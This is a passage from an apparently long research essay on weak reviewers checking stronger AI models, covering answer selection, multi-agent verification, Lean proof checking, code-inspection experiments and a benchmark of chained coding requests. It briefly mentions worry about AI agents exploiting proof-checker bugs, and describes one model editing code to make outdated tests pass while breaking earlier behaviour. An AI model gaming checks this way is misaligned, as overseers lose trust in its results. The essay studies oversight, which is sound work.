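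The training keeps a critique only if it is relevant and the revised answer is correct. This requires a way to check the answers, so the method doesn't yet show how to supervise work that nobody can grade.

### Choosing between answers

A reviewer can also be limited to choosing between answers. Zhang and Shrestha had the two models in each pair answer separately, then used a small statistical program to pick one of the two answers. The program based its choice on features such as the answers' length, whether they agreed, and the probability each model had assigned to its own words. The chosen answers were 1.2 points more accurate than the stronger model's own answers and 2.7 points more accurate than its answers after review by the weaker one.

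Choosing works better because both answers are still available when the decision is made. In the example of the numbers with three divisors, a chooser would have seen both Llama's 10 and Qwen's correct 11. In the review, Qwen never wrote down 11, so no one could pick it.

On average, the weaker model is right and the stronger model wrong on 7.5% of questions, so a perfect chooser could add at most 7.5 points to the stronger model's accuracy. The statistical program captured about 15% of that possible gain, and it had to learn from questions with known answers. Picking the answer whose model gave its own words the higher average probability requires no such questions, but it scored 3.7 points below the stronger model alone. An external AI judge scored 4.1 points above the stronger model, but it may be more capable than the models it was choosing between.

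The weaker model was poor at choosing between its own answer and the stronger model's. Zhang and Shrestha showed it both answers, unlabelled, on questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly. It ended with the right answer 58% to 62% of the time, depending on which answer came first. The stronger model alone was right on 73% of these questions, and the statistical program on 79%. So the weaker model's independent answer helps, but a more competent judge has to choose between the two.

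The best-known evidence for weak reviewers also comes from choosing among answers. In *Multi-Agent Verification*, Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025) had a strong model write 16 answers to each question. Several weaker verifiers then each checked one aspect of every answer, such as the logic, the units or the edge cases, and voted to approve or reject it. The answer with the most approvals was selected. This form of role decomposition with weak reviewers raised accuracy in seven of eight comparisons.

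The table also includes a baseline that Lifshitz and colleagues report separately. It takes the most common of the 16 answers and uses no verifier.

| Author and subject | One answer | Weak verifiers choose | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, mathematics | 64.7% | 72.7% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, general knowledge | 68.0% | 72.3% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, graduate science | 45.0% | 49.0% | 45.0% |
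| Gemini 1.5 Pro, programming | 84.0% | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 68.3% | 76.3% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o, general knowledge | 73.3% | 75.7% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o, graduate science | 54.0% | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4o, programming | 94.0% | 92.0% | 95.0% |

For GPT-4o, the stronger author, the verifiers never did better than picking the most common of its 16 answers. The improvement over a single answer came from having 16 attempts. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the verifiers beat the most common answer by up to four points, though the science and programming tests had only 100 questions each.

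Some of the verifiers weren't weaker than the models they checked, either. The verifiers ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-4o-mini on its own scored 69.0% in mathematics, slightly above both Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. It also beat Gemini 1.5 Pro in programming. Without those three comparisons, the verifiers' advantage over the most common answer is 0.6 and 4.0 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and −0.6, 0 and −3.0 for GPT-4o.

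This is little support for weak verifiers, but the baseline of taking the most common answer only works when many attempts end in the same number or letter. Sixteen designs for a payment system will all be different, so something has to judge them. A verifier that only chooses among the author's answers can also do limited harm, because its choice can't be worse than the author's worst answer.

### Does structure help more or less as the gap grows?

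Lifshitz and colleagues come closest to an answer. They compared a varied set of verifiers with the single best verifier asked the same number of times. When the two stronger models wrote the answers, the varied set scored 1.3 and 0.7 points higher on general knowledge. On graduate science, it scored 1 point higher for GPT-4o and 6 points lower for Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the answers came from the same small models that the verifiers ran on, the varied set did better in all four comparisons, by 0.4 to 8 points. This pattern would fit the ability view, but many of the differences amount to a handful of questions.

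The studies cited here do not settle the question. A better experiment would have the same weak models review work by models ranging from slightly to much more capable, with and without a checklist, and let them flag defects but not rewrite the work. If the checklist's benefit persisted as the capability gap grew, that would favour the instructions view. If the benefit shrank, that would favour the ability view. The experiment should also score detection separately from repair, to show whether weak reviewers can spot wrong answers that they can't fix. All of these studies measure honest mistakes, so they don't show whether a weak reviewer would notice a defect that the author was trying to conceal.

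### When a machine checks each step

A reviewer that can't produce the work can still be enough if the author has to break it into steps that a machine can check. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs in this form. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The kernel could never find an interesting proof, but it applies the same rules however long the proof is and whoever wrote it.

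In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. It has 17 million lines of Lean. At the pace of Fagan's inspections, about 150 lines an hour, reading it aloud once would take a team more than 110,000 hours. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day, on the basis of four checks:

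1. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people compiled the whole proof without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

Vetting the statement is the only step that requires understanding the mathematics. It matters because a machine will also accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. The Riemann hypothesis says that every zero of the zeta function lies on one particular line, apart from a known set of trivial exceptions. If someone wrote the statement to cover only zeros far to the right of that line, it would be true and easy to prove, because mathematicians have long known that there are none there, but the proof would not settle the hypothesis.

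People had written the statement before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* describes how it was added to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, along with a definition of the zeta function and proofs of several of its known properties. These proofs make the definition easier to trust, since a mistaken one would be unlikely to satisfy all the properties. The statement is also independent of the author under review. The earlier problem was who writes the checklist, and in this case experts had written it in advance, with the statement as its only item.

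The other checks guard against subtler failures. For example, a Lean proof could pass by assuming its conclusion as an axiom. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that one independently written checker finished checking the full proof in about 28 minutes.

Several checkers are necessary because a checker is a program and can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a short spike in 2026 in the number of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. Part of the response was to build a checker that was formally proved correct, and the community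 used it on the Riemann proof.

Most work does not come with a formal statement. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) presents a system for checking proofs in statistics papers, where each theorem must first be translated into Lean. One AI agent drafts the translation, another compares it with the paper before anyone tries to prove it, and Lean's kernel checks the finished proof. In three published papers, the system found the errors that the papers' own authors had later corrected.

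She and Wang gave the reviewing roles to the stronger of their two models, Claude Opus, and most of the writing to the cheaper Claude Sonnet. This is the reverse of what structured review is supposed to make possible, which is a weaker model reviewing a stronger one. The choice makes sense here because the kernel rejects a bad proof regardless of which model wrote it, but only the reviewer checks that the theorem was translated correctly, and a certificate for a mistranslated theorem is worthless.

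That comparison seems to take more ability in some cases than in others. When She and Wang had Opus check one of the papers without their system, it reported a theorem as proved after proving it for only one of two cases. Someone could notice the missing case by comparing the two statements. In another paper, the reviewing agent rejected a draft partly because one of its assumptions was false, which would have made the theorem true but empty. Noticing that takes real mathematical knowledge. She and Wang did not try the cheaper model as the reviewer, so their results don't show how many of these mistranslations it would have caught.

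## Which defects escape when a review is divided into parts?

A reviewer can study a piece of code carefully and still miss its defect if the evidence is elsewhere. This is common in object-oriented programs, which are made up of classes. Each class combines data with the operations on that data, and can inherit operations from another class. A single line may therefore call an operation defined in a second file, or one that a class in the second file inherits from a class in a third. Dunsmore, Roper and Wood, in *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, call a defect delocalised if a reader needs information from different places in the software to recognise it.

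### What the students missed

In the first experiment in *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code* (Dunsmore, 2002), third-year students at the University of Strathclyde read about 200 lines of Java with no checklist or other guidance. The code added videos and reservations to a library system. The students had just spent six weeks programming their own versions of that system, so they knew what it was for. Eighteen of them read a version with ten defects and found 6.3 on average. Another 23 read a version with a largely different set of ten and found 6.7 on average.

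To find nine of the 20 defects, students needed information from outside the 200 lines, which they were able to look up. On average, 51% of the students found each of these defects, compared with 76% for the other eleven. Six of the nine were each missed by at least half of the students, compared with two of the eleven.

Two of the three easier defects contradicted both the class diagram and what the students knew about libraries. Of the students, 91% found one and 100% found the other. This fits the system-knowledge view, since knowing what the program was for made up for not having the evidence on the page.

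In both versions, a loop deleted items from a list while stepping through it, and none of the 41 students noticed the problem. Whether such a loop goes wrong depends on what Java's list does when an item is removed from the middle, which the code under review doesn't show. Defects were also harder to notice when the relevant code was farther away within the same 200 lines. Only a third of the students noticed that the program called an operation named "purge" several lines too early. "Purge" was defined later in the code, and the students mostly read from top to bottom.

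Limited evidence from working programmers suggests the same. Dunsmore surveyed 13 professionals using a list of characteristics that problem defects might have. Twelve chose "information spread across several classes", six chose missing code, and nobody chose "all the information is in one method". However, the list came from the student experiment, and the respondents were volunteers. Dunsmore also cites a review by Duncan and colleagues that mentions preliminary work suggesting that most faults in object-oriented systems occur at the interfaces between objects.

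### Three ways to read scattered code

Dunsmore, Roper and Wood next tried an abstraction-driven technique based on stepwise abstraction. The reader starts with the classes that depend least on others and writes a short specification of each operation. When a later class calls that operation, the reader consults the specification instead of reading the code again. In an experiment with 64 students, the technique took longer than unstructured reading and found only slightly more defects, a difference that could be due to chance. But every defect was found by at least one student using the technique, while some were missed by all of the unstructured readers.

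*Practical Code Inspection Techniques for Object-Oriented Systems* describes the third experiment, which added a checklist and a technique based on use cases. Twenty-three students used each technique. The code contained 14 planted defects, eight of them delocalised.

| Technique | Defects found per reader | Recall | False alarms per reader | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 7.3 | 52% | 3.4 | 72 min |
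| Abstraction | 6.2 | 44% | 3.2 | 77 min |
| Use cases | 5.7 | 41% | 2.9 | 82 min |

The checklist did best on average, but the differences in defects found were not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.088). It may also have had an unfair advantage, because the researchers wrote it after two experiments with similar defects and then planted the new defects themselves. Some of its questions required readers to look outside the class they were reviewing. One was whether the class overrides an inherited operation wherever it needs different behaviour, which a reader can answer only by knowing what the class inherits.

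In an airline program, one use case is cancelling a booking, which a customer may do only if the flight leaves tomorrow or later. The reader turns this into three scenarios: the cancellation succeeds, there is no such booking, or the flight leaves today or has already left. For each one, the reader writes down what should happen, then follows the calls from object to object and checks that the code does the same. This shows how the rest of the program relies on a class, but the reader may never look at code that no use case reaches.

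Abstraction readers seemed to do best on delocalised defects. More of those defects had a detection rate above 60% in their group than in the other two. Omissions were hard to find with every technique, and one defect was missed by all 69 students. Dunsmore recommends teams that combine at least two techniques. That is reasonable if the techniques find different defects, but in the Lund experiment on perspectives, giving the second reader a different role added at most half a point of recall.

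### What a wider view changed at OpenAI

Many AI code reviewers have received only the edited lines of a change, perhaps with a little surrounding code. This is the fastest way to review, but it hides how the change affects code that depends on it. In December 2025, Trębacz reported that a GPT-5 reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI gave it access to the whole repository and let it run code. Training a model specifically for review improved the results further.

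This is a company's account of its own product, though the company had people grade comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. It also gave the reviewer both abilities at once, so we can't tell whether reading more code or running it made the difference.

OpenAI then varied how much reasoning its reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex, could do. Even when it used only a small fraction of the tokens spent writing the code, the reviewer found a large share of the known serious problems. More reasoning mostly reduced false alarms. But an earlier reviewing model had raised the known problems, which people then confirmed, so the test left out any defects that model missed. System-level defects are probably common among those. High recall on this test is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer can find the defects a divided review is most likely to miss.

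Recall was lower on code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, than on human code, and it fell faster as the reasoning budget shrank. Trębacz suggests that one kind of code may be harder to verify than the other, but this mostly restates the result. Codex and its reviewer use the same underlying model, so the reviewer may find Codex's mistakes plausible. Or Codex may catch its simpler mistakes while writing, which would leave harder ones for the reviewer. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

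### Changes that break earlier work

A coding agent that handles a series of requests can do each one as asked and still damage the program. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten models on 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The agent started each request in a new conversation, with the code as the last request had left it but no memory of earlier requests. Hidden tests, most of them from the projects' developers, checked the new behaviour and everything that earlier requests had established, and the agents never learned the results.

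On average, the models completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of the chains. They did much worse on a request when the code it built on contained an uncaught mistake. The quality of their code was otherwise a smaller problem, since they did nearly as well building on their own code as on the developers' when all the earlier work had passed its tests.

The first failure in a chain of requests is the most informative, because everything before it was working. In 38.5% of these first failures, the new code passed every test for its own request and broke only something older. A reviewer who checked the change only against its own request would have approved it. When a first failure broke older behaviour, the same agent had usually built that behaviour earlier in the chain, typically three requests before.

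One chain came from cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, which are labels that a programmer writes above a function. Each was supposed to turn the function into a command when used alone, and GPT-5.6 implemented this correctly. Request 9 asked for a way to put all three on the same function, and didn't mention using one alone. GPT-5.6 looked through the project's history, saw that the decorators were new, and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It rewrote them so that two of the three no longer did anything when used alone. The new code passed the test for request 9 but failed two tests from request 8.

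The new code looks correct when compared with request 9 alone, and its only fault is that it breaks a promise made in request 8. Five of the ten models kept that promise on their first attempt, so the code contained enough information for a cautious programmer to avoid the defect.

### How much could the reviewers have known?

Cuadron and Gupta also tested whether a second model could catch such mistakes. They took 109 wrong implementations from each of the ten models and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Each model reviewed all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written each one. The reviewers could write and run their own tests but did not have the hidden tests.

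Seven of the ten reviewers were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The table shows five of the ten reviewers.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Youden's J | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% | 0.15 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 3% | 0.08 | 10% |
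| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 2% | 0.03 | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% | 0.04 | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% | 0.01 | 9% |

GPT-6 Astra told 9% of pairs apart, rejecting the wrong implementation and accepting the correct one. Judging from its other rates, it did the opposite in about 7% of pairs and gave both implementations the same verdict in the remaining 84% or so. Its verdict therefore depended far more on the request than on the code.

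These results look much worse than OpenAI's, but the tasks differ. OpenAI compared its reviewer with one that saw less, and did not measure what share of all defects it found. The wrong implementations in Cuadron and Gupta's study had also already got past their authors, who ran tests before 97% of their submissions, so the reviewers had to find the defects that remained.

Some of those defects were hard or impossible to find with the information available. If the first failures are typical, about 39% of the wrong implementations broke only earlier behaviour. A reviewer can't confidently call that a defect without knowing what earlier requests asked for. Other implementations failed because a hidden test was stricter than the written request or conflicted with it. An AI judge that reran doubtful cases confirmed this for 795 of 4,787 failures, or 17%.

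If no reviewer could have detected either kind, the two kinds don't overlap, and the reviewed sample had the same mix, then 45% of the wrong implementations were detectable. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 23% of all the wrong implementations, so it would have caught about half of the detectable ones (0.23 ÷ 0.45). Claude Opus 5 would have caught a quarter. These assumptions are generous to the reviewers, who could at least see how the existing code behaved. Missing information may explain much of the poor result, but it leaves a large part unexplained even for the best reviewer.

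Ability probably explains some of the rest. Among the four Claude models, those that completed more chains were also better reviewers. But GPT-6 Astra completed slightly more chains than Claude Fable 5 and was a slightly worse reviewer.

Vague requests may explain the strict reviewers' false alarms. When four models wrote tests from a written request alone, the developers' correct code passed only 30% to 56% of the models' test suites. The models had evidently filled gaps in the request with their own expectations. A reviewer that misreads a request in the same way as the author will also miss the resulting error. The strict reviewers accepted 68% to 82% of the wrong implementations they had written themselves, compared with 37% to 52% of other models', even though nobody told them which were theirs.

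### Giving someone the whole system

The most direct remedy is to make one reviewer responsible for the whole. For people, the main drawback is the time this takes. The median project in Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark had about 1,200 lines at the start of its chain. At Fagan's pace of 150 lines an hour, a team would need eight hours to read it once, and most commercial systems are far larger. The specifications that abstraction readers write could save later reviewers time, but Dunsmore and colleagues did not test how much.

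An AI model can read 1,200 lines in moments, so a wider view takes it much less time. But the ten reviewers did badly even with the whole project in front of them. GPT-5.6 had the project's history when it broke the decorators, and even looked up the right change, but misjudged whether anyone was relying on it.

Wider context can also mislead. In another chain, Claude Fable 5 completed its request and then ran the project's existing tests. Two failed because they checked for a colon that had been removed in an earlier request. Fable put the colon back to make them pass, which broke two things established in earlier requests. A careful development team would have updated those tests when the colon was removed, but many real projects contain outdated tests and documents.

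Reading by use case is a faster way to look across parts. In the Strathclyde experiment it took only ten minutes longer than the checklist, though it found the fewest defects. Its value depends on who writes the use cases. A reader with a use case for a single decorator would have caught the cleo defect, but one whose use cases all came from request 9 would have missed it. Ranking the use cases by importance, as in the taxi experiment, helps readers find the critical defects first but doesn't add any use cases that are missing.

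### Writing down what each part promises

If there had been a note from request 8 that each decorator must also work alone, GPT-5.6 could not have concluded that there was nothing to preserve. Cuadron and Gupta have some evidence that such records help. In one experiment, they let the agent read and run the developers' tests for earlier requests. For the two models with reliable results, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, this raised success on the next request by four to five percentage points. Both already succeeded about 93% to 95% of the time, so the visible tests removed most of the remaining failures.

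Part of this gain arose because the tests also revealed names and conventions that the next request's hidden tests expected. And the experiment measured how well agents write code, not how well they review it. But a reviewer can use the same tests, and noticing a failure takes little skill.

Someone has to write these promises and keep them current. For the median request in the benchmark, the developers added 31 lines of tests and 50 lines of other material, mostly code. Written promises also can't expose a false assumption that everyone shares, such as that −1 means a failed sensor in the frost alarm example.

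### Running the system

Running a program can reveal a defect that nobody recognised while reading it, but whether it does depends on who chooses what to run. The agents' own tests hardly helped. Of the submissions that followed a passing test run, 8.3% failed the hidden tests for their own request, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. The reviewers' tests did little better, and the best reviewer's tests told only 13% of pairs apart. Both agents and reviewers mostly checked their own understanding of the request.

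An independent check is more useful, even if it gives almost no detail. Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed, and gave it one chance to repair the work, after each request that left a test failing, except the last in a chain. Chain completion rose by 1 to 22 points across ten models, and the gain was statistically clear for seven of them. Naming the failing tests helped more. In a direct comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 45% of its failures when it was told which tests had failed, and 17% when it was told only that verification had failed.

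This is encouraging for weak reviewers, because someone who can't read the code can still use the program and report that it doesn't work. But the message in the experiment came from hidden tests, which catch failures much more reliably than a person trying out a feature. False alarms matter too. In an experiment with two models, wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most two points, while rejecting half of them eliminated most of the benefit.

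Each run of the tests cost about a tenth of a cent, not counting the much larger cost of writing them. The repairs added 47 to 294 model calls per chain. They also broke things that had worked, which raised the share of chains with at least one such break by 3 to 9 percentage points.

Checking the code before the next request is worth some extra effort. Only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed during a chain, depending on the model, passed again later in it. Cuadron and Gupta also gave three models the same next request on two versions of the code, one with an undetected mistake and the other the developers' correct version. The models failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on the code with the mistake, though for one model the difference could be chance.

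A test shows only what happens under the conditions the tester sets up. For example, the 27 queries from three layers of retries would appear only in a test where the database fails.
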